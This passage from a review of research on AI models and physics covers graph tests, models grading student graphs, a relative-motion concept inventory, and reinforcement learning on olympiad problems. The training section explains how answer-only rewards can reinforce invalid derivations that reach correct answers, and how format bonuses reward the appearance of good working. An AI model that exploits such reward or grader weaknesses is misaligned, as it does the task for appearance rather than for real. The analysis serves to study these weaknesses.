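| ChatGPT-4, October 2023 | 41.7% | 81.6% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT-4, April 2024 | 42.4% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 58.6% | 16.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5, reported November 2026 | 84% | 40% | 100% |

Both changes began long before GPT-5. Scores on item 14 had already dropped by April 2024, and GPT-5 did better on that item than GPT-4o. GPT-4o had already answered item 24 correctly every time.

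In item 14, the solver must choose which of five acceleration graphs matches a velocity graph. This means finding the slope of each part of the velocity graph and then finding the option that shows those slopes. Stone and colleagues think GPT-5 misread the options. That is plausible, because a model that has worked out the right acceleration must still read five more graphs. Sudden changes may be a particular problem. An acceleration graph jumps wherever the velocity graph has a corner, and *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) reports that models often misread sharp spikes and drops in line charts, repeating earlier values or assuming a smoother trend.

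Still, this explanation is tentative, because Stone and colleagues recorded GPT-5's explanations but analysed only its choices. A model that worked out the slopes wrongly could get the same score. Neither account explains why the first version of ChatGPT-4 did so well on this item.

The comparison with the earlier model has other weaknesses. The original study supplied only a screenshot, while Stone and colleagues also asked for an answer with two sentences of reasoning. They call the earlier model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4.1 in another. Its scores on items 14 and 24 match those of ChatGPT-4 from October 2023, so the 41-point gain covers several generations of models. Compared with GPT-4.1, which scored 73.1%, the gain would be only 11 points. In mid-2025, o3 had already scored 88.5%, higher than GPT-5's 84%, though the prompts differed there too.

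Newer models also make mistakes with graphs and diagrams outside school physics. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) asked models to count, compare and calculate from plotted values in scientific figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 78.4%.

### Models as graders of graphs

To mark students' graphs, a model must know the right answer and also judge whether each drawing shows the required motion, even when the drawing is poor. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) examined this in November 2026 with artificial answers to four exercises. One exercise asks for the velocity graph of a car that goes forward, stops for a few seconds and then goes backward. The rubric gives three points for the forward motion, four for the stop and three for the reverse motion.

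The researchers made the answers in two ways. For the first set, they put correct graphs through Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with instructions to imitate a student's pencil sketch. GPT-5.1 graded the resulting 1,196 images, which were distorted by varying amounts. For the second set, they took a graph that answered a different exercise and blended its curve towards the correct one in five steps. GPT-6 Astra graded these 6,000 images.

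One of the distorted velocity graphs was broken into disconnected pieces with branching lines, so the car seemed to have several velocities at once. GPT-5.1 gave the graph 10 out of 10. It justified the four points for stopping by saying that a flat segment lay on the line of zero velocity. But a flat segment shows only that the velocity is constant, and the axes were too damaged to show clearly where zero was.

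GPT-5.1 did not give every drawing full marks. It gave the 300 distorted versions of this exercise an average of 8.16, and at least 16 of them got less than 6. Its instructions were also part of the problem, because they told it to judge each criterion separately and included no criterion for whether the drawing made sense as a graph. But the unsupported statement about zero velocity was the model's own mistake. Its explanation described the motion that the rubric asked for, and the model had the rubric however bad the drawing was.

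The researchers later discussed the broken graph with GPT-6 Astra. It first criticised the unclear zero line, and mentioned the broken and branching curves only after the researchers pointed them out. The conversation was informal, but it suggests that a second model should not be the only check on the first.

GPT-6 Astra drew some careful distinctions in its own grading. The exercise required a stop lasting a few seconds, but one position graph rose to a narrow peak and fell again. GPT-6 Astra gave no points for the stop, because a car that turns round is at rest for only an instant. In a velocity graph that stayed above zero, it did not count a flat stretch as a stop or a downward slope as reverse motion. A car whose velocity falls from 5 to 2 m/s is still going forward. Students often miss this distinction between slope and height. These judgements do not show that GPT-6 Astra is the better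 grader, since the two models had different images, instructions and rules for partial credit.

Other doubtful marks came from the rubric. It required, for example, a slope greater than 0.1 for forward motion and a second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes) greater than 0.05 for acceleration. The researchers meant these cutoffs only to stop small wobbles in a drawing from counting as motion, but they did not tell the models this. They also gave no units or scale, and most of the blended graphs had no numbers on their axes. A line that climbs one grid square for each square across has a slope of 1 and passes if the grader counts squares, but if each square is 0.05 metres high and one second wide, the slope is 0.05 m/s and the line fails.

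GPT-6 Astra handled this gap in different ways. It gave one position graph 2.5 of the 3 points for acceleration, noting that the curve bent upwards but that nobody could measure the curvature without numbers on the axes. For another graph, it used the grid spacing as a scale and gave all 3 points. The first graph may have deserved full marks, but the instructions gave no basis for deciding, and a human grader who followed them literally would have had the same difficulty.

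The study does not show how often either model grades wrongly, because Zammel and colleagues did not compare all the scores with marks from human graders. In the second set, the prompt also included each image's file name, and names such as "04_closer_to_target.png" could have hinted at how good the graph was supposed to be. For the set-ups they tried, the researchers advise teachers to review every score, including full marks, before it becomes final.

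## A concept test the models had not seen: relative motion

The mechanics and graph tests described so far had all circulated for years before anyone gave them to a language model. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* describes an experiment that Tufino and colleagues began in December 2025 using a test that had not, the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory. It has 21 multiple-choice questions on how motion looks to observers who are themselves moving.

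This test covers ideas that go back to Galileo and Newton, without Einstein's effects. It is mainly about the frame of reference, the point of view from which someone measures positions and velocities. A passenger on a steadily moving boat can use Newton's laws just as someone on the bank can. In an accelerating frame, such as a braking bus, the laws work only if you add fictitious forces, like the one that seems to throw the passengers forward.

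The test comes from *A diagnostic multiple-choice questionnaire on student misconceptions about relativity in classical mechanics* (Zamboni, Marzari and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trial with about 260 physics undergraduates. The paper appeared in January 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data, and neither the questions nor the answers had been online before then.

Some of the situations had appeared in print before, though. *Investigating the Principle of Relativity and the Principle of Equivalence* (Marzari, Di Mauro and colleagues, 2023) includes questions about a drone crossing a river, water in a container on a slope, and a pendulum in a falling lift, and the models may have trained on these. But the older drone question was about the drone's path instead of its speed, and several of the models' worst results came on these scenarios, so any earlier exposure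 did not help them much.

### How the researchers classified the answers

Tufino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the lighter, faster Gemini 3 Flash. They submitted a screenshot of each question to each model 30 times, which gave 1,890 responses. They prompted the models to describe the picture, then work through the physics, then choose a letter.

This structure let the researchers check each response separately for three kinds of error. A response had a visual error if it misdescribed the picture, and a reasoning error if it misapplied the physics, whether or not it had the picture right. It had a coordination error if the chosen letter did not follow from what the model had written. A model that misreads a drawing, but applies the right law to the scene it described and picks the matching option, therefore makes only a visual error.

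The scheme grew out of one in Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024), *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*. That paper used "coordination" differently, to mean trouble with applying representations in space, such as the right-hand rule, so the counts in the two studies are not directly comparable.

Two researchers independently marked 180 of GPT-5.2's responses, most of them to difficult questions, and disagreed on only two. One person then marked the rest. The marks describe what a model wrote, which may not reflect what went wrong inside it. Some of the marks also overlap. In the questions about water on a slope, the model's first description of the picture was often too vague to judge, so the researchers used its later description of its chosen drawing, given during its physics argument.

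### The scores

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on the test, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%. A comparison group of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento, tested after studying the topic, averaged 62%. On 11 of the 21 questions, all three models were right in nearly every attempt, including one question that only 30% of the students answered correctly. Recall of published answers cannot explain these results, although the underlying physics is standard textbook material.

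The ranking of the models is less informative than it seems because the Gemini models ran with reasoning set to high, Google's default, while GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off. The researchers turned it off because they wanted a temperature of 0.7, as in earlier studies, and OpenAI's interface does not let users set the temperature when reasoning is on. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 averaged 85% to 86%, close to Gemini 3 Pro. Flash's lead over Pro is harder to dismiss, since both had the same settings and Pro did not beat Flash on any question.

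### The drone and the boat

In question 4, Roberto sits on a bridge and sees Alice pass on a boat moving along the river at constant speed. At that moment, a drone takes off from point P and flies at constant speed to point Q on the opposite bank. Is the drone's speed in Alice's frame greater than, equal to, or less than its speed in Roberto's frame, or is it impossible to determine without knowing the speeds of the boat and the drone?

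The drone flies straight across the river. Suppose it does so at 4 m/s while the boat moves at 3 m/s. To find the drone's velocity in her own frame, Alice subtracts the boat's velocity. That leaves 4 m/s across the river and 3 m/s backwards along it, at right angles to each other, so the speed is

√(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s

For a drone at speed u and a boat at speed v, the result is √(u² + v²). This is greater than u whenever the boat is moving, so one can answer "greater" without knowing the numerical speeds.

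However, only the drawing shows the right angle, and its perspective makes the line from P to Q look slanted. A solver who takes the slant literally is solving a different problem. Suppose the drone flies at 5 m/s on a diagonal, covering 4 metres across and 3 metres downstream every second. If the boat also moves downstream at 3 m/s, Alice keeps level with the drone and measures only 4 m/s. If the boat moves at 6 m/s, she measures √(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s, the same as Roberto. At 8 m/s, she measures √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 m/s. Her measurement can be lower than Roberto's, the same or higher, so "impossible to determine" is the right answer to the misread drawing.

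GPT-5.2 chose that option in all 30 attempts. Each time, the coders marked its description of the picture as wrong, its physics as correct, and its chosen letter as consistent with both. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would fail 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro misread the same line, but less regularly. It chose "greater" 12 times, "impossible to determine" 12 times and "less" 6 times. In four of the six "less" answers, it added the assumption that boats are generally slower than drones. This assumption leads to "less" on the diagonal above, because Alice measures a lower speed than Roberto whenever the boat moves at under 6 m/s. Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly 28 times out of 30. So did 84% of the students, so most people read the perspective as intended.

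### Water on a slope

Questions 15 and 16 show a container of water sliding down an inclined plane, first without friction and then with it. The solver has to pick the drawing that shows the water's surface at the right tilt.

The surface of still water is perpendicular to gravity. In an accelerating container, the surface settles perpendicular to the effective gravity, which is the vector g minus the container's acceleration. On a slope of angle θ, gravity has a component g sin θ down the slope and a component g cos θ into it. Without friction, the container accelerates down the slope at g sin θ. Subtracting this acceleration leaves only the component into the slope, so the water's surface is parallel to the slope.

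Friction reduces the acceleration to g sin θ − μg cos θ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Effective gravity now has a component along the slope, so the surface tilts back towards the horizontal by an angle whose tangent is μ. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.2, that angle is about 11 degrees, so the surface lies about 19 degrees from the horizontal.

People find this hard too. When Marzari and colleagues gave the frictionless case to 24 mathematics and physics students who had passed two mechanics courses, 8% answered correctly. In the new test, 21% of students answered the frictionless case correctly and 39% answered the case with friction correctly.

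Both Gemini models got the frictionless question right every time, while GPT-5.2 got it right twice and chose the same wrong drawing in the other 28 attempts. All three models did badly only on the version with friction, which Flash got right 17 times, Pro 10 times and GPT-5.2 once. The coders attributed most of these failures to misread drawings. This is plausible because the options differ mainly in the tilt of a line inside a container that is itself tilted.

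### A falling pendulum and the word "comoving"

GPT-5.2 also made mistakes unrelated to pictures. In question 17, a pendulum with a rigid rod is in free fall, as in a lift whose cable has snapped. In the lift's frame the effective gravity is zero, so the bob's speed stays constant. The rod still holds the bob at a fixed distance from the pivot, so it moves in a circle. If it was moving at 2 m/s on a one-metre rod when the cable broke, it would complete a turn in 2π × 1/2, or about 3.1 seconds.

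Both Gemini models always gave this answer, and GPT-5.2 gave it in 18 of 30 attempts. In the other 12, GPT-5.2 described the scene correctly but argued that the centripetal (inward) acceleration that keeps the bob on its circle "cannot be sustained". It concluded that the bob would move in a straight line, found no such option, and picked a parabola as "the closest description". The coders recorded both a reasoning error and a coordination error.

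Question 1 concerns the acceleration of a body in a frame fixed to that body. The body never changes position in such a frame, so its acceleration there is zero, whatever its acceleration relative to the ground. But the English translation called this frame "comoving", and the answer depends on what that word means. In some treatments of special relativity, a comoving frame moves at a constant velocity and matches the body's velocity only for an instant. A car braking at 5 m/s² is momentarily at rest in that kind of frame, but its acceleration there is still 5 m/s², just as the teddy bear is still accelerating when it is at rest at the top of its flight.

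GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer in one of 30 attempts when the question used the word "comoving", and in 24 of 30 when the researchers replaced it with "attached". The Gemini models were right every time with either wording. GPT-5.2's original failure was therefore largely a reasonable reading of an ambiguous term, though six errors remained after the correction. The researchers changed the wording only after seeing the result, and GPT-5.2's average of 73% includes the change. With the original wording, its average would have been about 70%.

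### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Because the coders marked every response, they also found errors in responses that reached the correct answer. All three models misread the drawing in question 3 much as they misread the one in the drone question, but the slant was irrelevant to question 3, and they always answered it correctly. On the frictionless water question, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the drawings in 23 of its 30 attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in 25. Both still scored 100% because the mistake was about one of the wrong options.

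GPT-5.2 answered the question about water with friction correctly only once, and by a luckier accident. It argued that the water's surface would be steeper than the slope. That would require the container to accelerate downhill faster than gravity alone could make it, but friction reduces its acceleration. The model then misread the drawings and chose the correct one by mistake. A student who checked the answer against the key and trusted the explanation would learn something false.

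In rare cases, a model also reasoned soundly but gave a wrong answer. Question 6 is about how a falling apple moves for an observer on an accelerating train. If the train sets off from rest just as the apple drops, the observer sees the apple gain speed downwards and backwards in fixed proportion, so it follows a straight slanted line. In one response, GPT-5.2 explained why the path should be straight, but then concluded that the apple had to follow a parabola because it was a projectile.

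### What more reasoning changed

The researchers repeated the whole test with GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning effort. The preprint of *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* gives the scores for each question. The table shows the six questions that were most difficult for the models.

| Question | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium | GPT-5.2, high |
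|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: drone and boat | 84% | 93% | 40% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15: water, no friction | 21% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| 16: water, friction | 39% | 57% | 33% | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| 17: falling pendulum | 31% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 20: visual errors dominant | 53% | 93% | 13% | 10% | 63% | 50% |
| 21: orbital motion | 81% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 97% | 93% |

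With reasoning, the physics errors mostly disappeared. Without it, GPT-5.2 had misapplied the physics in all 17 of its wrong answers about orbital motion, but at medium effort it gave only one wrong answer. The pendulum errors disappeared completely. The drone error barely changed, with two correct answers at medium effort and four at high, because a model that starts from the wrong geometry still reaches "impossible to determine" when it works more carefully.

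Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning repairs faulty physics but cannot make up for a misread image. The frictionless water question doesn't quite fit this conclusion, because GPT-5.2's score rose from 7% to 90% with reasoning even though the coders had attributed its errors mainly to misreading the drawing. Perhaps longer reasoning sometimes leads a model to correct its reading of the image, or perhaps some of those errors were about physics. The coders examined only the responses GPT-5.2 wrote without reasoning, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

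GPT-5.2 did worse at high effort than at medium on two visual questions, 16 and 20. The researchers call this over-thinking, in which too much scrutiny leads the model to discard a correct option. The evidence is thin because the drops were from 7 correct answers to 4 and from 19 to 15, and differences of that size often arise by chance in 30 attempts.

Correcting a model's description of a figure tests more directly whether the figure is the source of its errors. Syal, Prince and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education*, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 44 textbook problems with essential figures. The models had solved 74% of these, compared with 96% of text-only problems, though some of the text-only runs used different versions of the models. For each of the 34 wrong answers, the researchers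 asked the model to describe the figure, corrected only what was visibly wrong, such as the direction of an arrow, and asked it to solve the problem.

This fixed all 17 of the errors they had classed as purely visual, but only four of the nine caused by a wrong assumption or the wrong physics. The models might have corrected some of the 17 on a second attempt anyway. Even so, the difference between the groups supports the view that these models can often do the physics but lack the right picture to apply it to.

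### How the results changed with newer versions

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, less than four months after releasing it, so nobody can repeat that part of the experiment exactly. When the researchers reran the test at Google's recommended temperature of 1.0, they had to use its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at medium effort. The new model answered question 20 correctly every time, up from 13% for the old one, but accuracy on the drone question fell from 40% to 17%.

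Gemini 3 Flash, which was still available, also scored differently at the higher temperature. Its score on water with friction dropped from 57% to 23%, while its score on the drone question rose from 93% to 100%. A score on a single question therefore applies only to one version of a model at one setting. The trouble with perspective drawings and tilted surfaces persisted even as individual scores changed.

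Later models will also have had more chance to see the test. PhysPort now offers the *Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI)* to teachers as a restricted download, and the published study includes the drone question and explains the answer.

### Comparison with the students

In 2023, many of ChatGPT's wrong answers on the Force Concept Inventory were ones that beginners also choose. On this test, however, a model's most common wrong answer differed from the students' in all eight cases where the model answered a question correctly in fewer than half of its attempts. Five of these cases involved GPT-5.2 without reasoning and three involved Gemini 3 Pro. The models' and students' most common wrong answers matched only on some questions that the models usually got right. For example, all four times GPT-5.2 got the question about the apple and the train wrong, it chose the option that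 43% of the students had chosen.

When the models got a question wrong repeatedly, they also tended to choose the same distractor. GPT-5.2 did so in all 28 of its wrong answers about water without friction and all 17 about orbital motion. Gemini 3 Pro did so in all 26 of its wrong answers to question 20, but GPT-5.2's most common distractor on that question accounted for only 14 of its 27 errors.

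To test this pattern across the whole inventory, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the answers to each question, a measure of how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. GPT-5.2's answers to the drone question were all the same, so their entropy is zero. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were split 40, 40 and 20 per cent, which gives an entropy of about 1.5 bits. An even split among four options would give 2 bits. The researchers compared each model with the students question by question, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they are consistently in one direction. All three models' answers were more concentrated than the students' (p < 0.005).

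That result is limited evidence about the models' errors because the entropy calculation includes correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash had zero entropy on 16 questions because it always chose the correct option. Answers from a class in which everyone knew the material would be just as concentrated. The counts of wrong answers are better evidence that the models' errors cluster.

The comparison also sets 267 students who each answered once against one model that answered 30 times. A student with a firm misconception might well give the same wrong answer 30 times too. The students also took the test on paper in Italian, while the models saw screenshots in English. The translation of a single word can matter a lot, as "comoving" showed. Tufino and colleagues acknowledge these problems and treat the comparison of individual distractors as exploratory.

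## Olympiad problems and training by reinforcement learning

When GPT-5.2 answered the relative-motion questions with reasoning turned on, most of its physics errors disappeared. Developers train models to reason this way largely through reinforcement learning. Olympiad problems suit such training because they are difficult but usually have a final answer that a program can check.

The best-known contest is the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), to which each country sends up to five secondary-school students. Its 2025 theory exam had three problems worth ten points each, averaging about five pages and five figures per problem. Models improved on it quickly. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) lists 21.4 points out of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and all 30 for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

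### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries problems and an automatic check determines which attempts earn a reward. The trainers need a final answer for each problem, but not a worked solution or a human marker. Yang (2026) used this method in *Physics-R1* to train a small open model on 2,268 physics problems.

For each problem, Yang's model writes 16 solutions. A program rewards each solution based only on its final answer, which it compares with the reference solution. The reward is 1 if the answer is a number within 1% of the reference or an equivalent formula, and 0 otherwise.

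The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for solution i, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the problem of the car and the fallen tree, where the right answer is 10 metres. One solution gives 10. Another stops at 60, the distance the car travels. The remaining two treat all five seconds as braking, which gives 20, and misread the graph, which gives 0. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, so the advantages are:

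- right answer: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58

Finally, the program adjusts the model's weights so that every token in the right solution becomes slightly more probable at its place in the text, and every token in the wrong solutions slightly less probable. A larger advantage produces a larger change. Yang's version also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises it for drifting far from its starting point. The process then repeats with other problems.

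If a share p of the attempts is right, the formula gives each right answer an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). A rare success therefore gets a large advantage, about 3.9 for a single right answer among 16 attempts. If all attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang removed such problems in advance, which cut the set by roughly 22%.

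Other trainers also look for problems of medium difficulty. *P1* (2025) describes an open model for olympiad physics whose training includes filtering problems by how often the model already solves them. *P1-VL* describes its successor, which accepts images and is trained on gradually harder problems.

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 gives a rough idea of what this training changes. They share a base model, but R1 went through much more reinforcement learning of this kind. Dan and colleagues tested both on three sets of textbook problems without pictures, 193 in all. V3 averaged 59.5% and R1 averaged 75.9%. The researchers had a language model sort the mistakes. Failures to break a problem into the right steps fell from 36 with V3 to 7 with R1, calculation errors from 17 to 6, and wrong or missing assumptions from 10 to 6. The reward isn't based directly on steps or assumptions, but solutions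 that handle them well are more likely to end in the right answer.

### Right answers from wrong derivations

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it can also reinforce bad physics. Suppose the task is to find the radius of a black hole of mass M. A solver could set the Newtonian kinetic energy of something moving at the speed of light equal to the energy it needs to escape:

½mc² = GMm/r, so r = 2GM/c²

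This is the correct radius, but the derivation is wrong. Neither the formula for kinetic energy nor Newton's law of gravity holds under these conditions, and the errors happen to cancel. The solution would earn a reward of 1, and the invalid steps would become more probable along with the rest. A sound derivation with an arithmetic error in the last line would earn 0, and its valid steps would become less probable.

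Over many problems, some of this should average out. If the same solver uses Newtonian physics to calculate how much the Sun bends passing starlight, it gets half the correct value and receives no reward. But this correction works only if the training set includes problems on which the bad method fails.

An obvious remedy is to give marks for the working. Yang tried a reward with small bonuses for a properly formatted answer, recognisable units and well-formed fractions, and a penalty for violating a conservation law. Yang shows how this can go wrong using eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are right and score 1. A neatly written solution that arrives at 42.0 scores 0.45, while one that arrives at 19.8, just outside the 1% tolerance, scores 0.25 because it has no fractions. Under the simple reward, each wrong solution would have an advantage of −1. With the bonuses,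 the formula gives the 42.0 solution an advantage of only about −0.45, so training discourages it less than the near miss.

In a comparison of single training runs, the model trained with the simple reward did better on three of four tests with open-ended answers and about equally well on the fourth. Yang's bonuses mostly measured how the working looked, so grading the working might still help if the grader could reliably judge the physics, though such graders are hard to build.

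Some olympiad scores have the same weakness as the reward. The graders used for P1 and its successor gave each solution the higher of two marks, one for the answer and one for the steps. Huang points out that a right answer therefore always got full credit, whatever the reasoning.

### What physics training has achieved

Yang started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model small enough to train on four processors in about 30 hours. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, used supervised fine-tuning instead. They had a stronger model write solutions to 4,000 textbook problems, then trained weaker models to reproduce those solutions. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a supplied solution, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts.

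| Starting model and training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reinforcement learning (Yang) | 500 olympiad problems kept out of training | 8.0% | 26.3% |
| Same | OlympiadBench physics | 39.3% | 46.2% |
| Same | PhysReason | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuning on solutions (Zheng and colleagues) | PHYSICS test set | 27.7% | 40.2% |
| Same | OlympiadBench physics | 29.3% | 45.9% |

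The two groups used different graders, so their OlympiadBench scores are not comparable. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model also improved outside physics, going from 0% to 22.5% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest.

Yang's rise from 8.0% to 26.3% should be read cautiously, because about 14% of the reference solutions were marking schemes or pointed to a figure, so no grader could use them properly. The scores also depended heavily on the grader. With a more lenient model marking the answers, the starting score was 27.0% and one of the three trained versions scored 40.2%, which reduces the gain from 18 points to 13.

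Part of the gain came from better presentation. Yang read 30 of the roughly 92 newly solved problems and found that the original model had often failed to commit to a final answer. Training fixed that, but not the gaps in the model's physics. Both the original and the trained model failed graduate-level problems on perturbation theory, a method for finding approximate solutions.

### From gold-medal scores to a perfect exam

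The strongest systems have reached gold-medal level on the IPhO theory exam. In 2025, *Physics Supernova*, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23.5 points, which would have placed it 14th among 406 contestants. P1 scored 21.2, though it could not see the exam's figures. Its successor could see them but scored 21.0. Huang suspects that it misread them. The difference is too small to prove that, but seeing the figures evidently gave it no clear advantage.

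Jian, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* that their agent scored 313 out of 320 points on the theory exam of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad, well above the best student's score. The agent breaks a solution into small steps, then checks and revises them repeatedly.

In March 2026, Huang's agent got a perfect IPhO score in all five of its runs. For the problem that needed no measurements, it wrote four independent solutions to each part and merged them. For the other two problems, it could also run Python code to measure distances on the figures. Huang prepared the figures by hand, cropping empty background and separating panels, because Gemini uses a fixed number of tokens for each image. Huang also corrected a few errors in the exam materials, including a contradiction between two figures over whether a gas cloud was approaching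 or receding.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out after the exam, so it may have trained on the solutions. Huang replies that Gemini 3 Deep Think, an earlier Google system that could also have trained on them, scored only 26.3. That is some reassurance, but an automatic grader marked Deep Think's answers, while Huang graded those of Huang's agent by hand. Memorised solutions would not have given the agent the measurements it had to make unless they included those measurements.

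In *ScienceArena* (2026), gold medallists marked five models' answers to the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads. In physics, they found that the models derived individual steps well but that their reasoning across the whole problem was fragile. This weakness lowers scores on IPhO problems because later parts often use earlier results.

### Two attempts to classify the errors

To see where answers go wrong, Yang had one person with graduate training in physics sort 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong or partly right answers to OlympiadBench problems, which the model attempted without figures. The published counts add up to 98.

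| Type of error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Answered a neighbouring subpart | 30 |
| Used the wrong physics or left out an important effect | 22 |
| Made a small calculation error | 16 |
| Worked on a different problem in the prompt | 10 |
| Used the right approach but slipped in the arithmetic, deserving partial credit | 8 |
| Gave a formula instead of a number, or the reverse | 7 |
| Had the right expression but the wrong order of magnitude | 5 |
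| Made a sign error | 0 |
| Misread a diagram | 0 |

In 47 cases, the model answered a different question or gave the wrong kind of answer. Olympiad prompts often contain several subparts, and a good derivation of part (b) gets no credit when the task is part (c). These failures are more like reporting how far the car travels when the question asks for its distance from the tree than like misunderstanding braking.

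The zero counts are less informative. The model could not misread diagrams because it saw none, though a missing figure may have caused some of the errors classed as wrong physics. The absence of sign errors is more surprising, since students often make them. But each answer received only one label, so a sign error that was part of a larger mistake could have been labeled as something else.

In Yang's test of 59 problems from the Estonian Physics Olympiad, Sonnet 4.5 solved 18 in the original Estonian but only 8 in the organisers' English translation. It solved 13 only in Estonian and 3 only in English. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Yang attributes the difference to changes in wording. Memorisation could also explain it, because the Estonian problems and solutions have been public for years.

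Claude Opus 4.6 made a different mix of errors on PhysElite, a collection of 11,586 problems with diagrams. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, took the problems from the practice materials of students who had won first prizes in Chinese competitions. They classified 100 of the model's wrong answers:

- misreading the physical set-up or conditions: 31%
- choosing or applying a physical law wrongly: 25%
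- errors in algebra: 18%
- incomplete derivations: 13%
- errors in geometry or in reading an image: 8%
- purely numerical errors: 6%

These figures add up to 101%, and the boundaries between the types are loose. One example concerns the radiation from a hot black body. The task is to prove that the peak of its energy spectrum, plotted against wavelength, grows as the fifth power of the temperature T. The height of the spectrum at wavelength λ is proportional to

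1 / [λ⁵(e^(hc/λkT) − 1)]

At the peak, λT always has the same value, so the exponential does not change and the peak's height is proportional to 1/λ⁵, and therefore to T⁵. The model instead used the law for the total energy, which grows as T⁴. Xu and colleagues class this error as misreading the set-up, but it could equally well be classed as using the wrong law.

Even so, more than half of the errors came from setting up the problem, and few came from arithmetic.

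### Why PhysElite scores are so low

Grok 4.2, the best of 18 models on PhysElite, answered 33.7% of the problems correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.1%, GPT-5.2 24.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 21.8%. Yet o4-mini, an older model, had scored 96% on text-only textbook problems, and Huang's agent answered every problem on an olympiad exam correctly.

Some of the failures come from misreading images. In one problem, light passes through a thin film, and the solver must find the film's thickness d from a graph with evenly spaced peaks. The formula is d = c/(2nΔν), where n is the refractive index and Δν is the spacing between peaks. The graph has about 34 peaks across 80 terahertz, so the spacing is about 2.35 terahertz and the film is about 50 micrometres thick. Claude Opus 4.6 derived the formula correctly but read the spacing as 10 terahertz and got 11.5 micrometres.

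But images cannot be the main explanation. The older model o3-mini received no images and still came third, with 26.2%, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did receive them. Extra diagrams showing intermediate stages of the solution raised the scores of six models by at most 2.7 points. Huang's agent also had to measure figures to get its perfect score.

The marking probably matters more. PhysElite counts a problem as correct only if every subpart is right, while the IPhO awards points for each subpart. On problems with four subparts, a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each one right would earn about 80% of the points at an olympiad but complete only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the problems. The students in the comparison group scored just 48.5% under this rule, even though Xu and colleagues kept the best result from two or three students for each problem.

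Marking the steps produced a separate score, 47.6 out of 100 for Grok 4.2, which was higher than its score for final answers. It also raises doubts about some of the right answers. Grok 4.2 fully completed only 21.8% of the problems. If that means every step got full marks, at least a third of its right answers included a step that the graders faulted. Some of the faults were minor. In one case, GPT-5.2, one of the graders, took half a mark off a correct entropy calculation because it lacked an explanation of why the formula applied.

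The models also worked without tools. When Xu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python on 400 of the problems, its score rose by 15 points, although that sample had a larger share of numerical problems than the full set. Huang's agent could use Python for its measurements and combine several attempts.

The researchers rated only 14% of the problems as hard, so they did not simply choose extremely hard ones. Four leading models scored over 10 points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones, while the students did worse as difficulty rose. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have trained models on competition problems, which resemble the hard group more than everyday practice exercises do. This explanation is plausible but untested, and unreliable reference solutions to the medium problems could produce the same pattern.

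To check their reference solutions, the researchers compared 800 records with the scanned originals, looking for missing or inconsistent steps, and found no faulty solutions. They apparently did not solve the problems again, so a mistake in the original practice material could survive the check. One sample solution printed in the paper, about three masses sliding inwards along spiral tracks, gives (π/2)√(√3) as 3.083, when the value is about 2.07. It also treats each mass as falling straight towards the centre, though the track carries it once around on the way, which makes the journey about nine times longer. A model that solved this problem correctly would have been marked wrong, but one example cannot show how common such mistakes are.

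## Expert re-marking of answers that had been scored wrong

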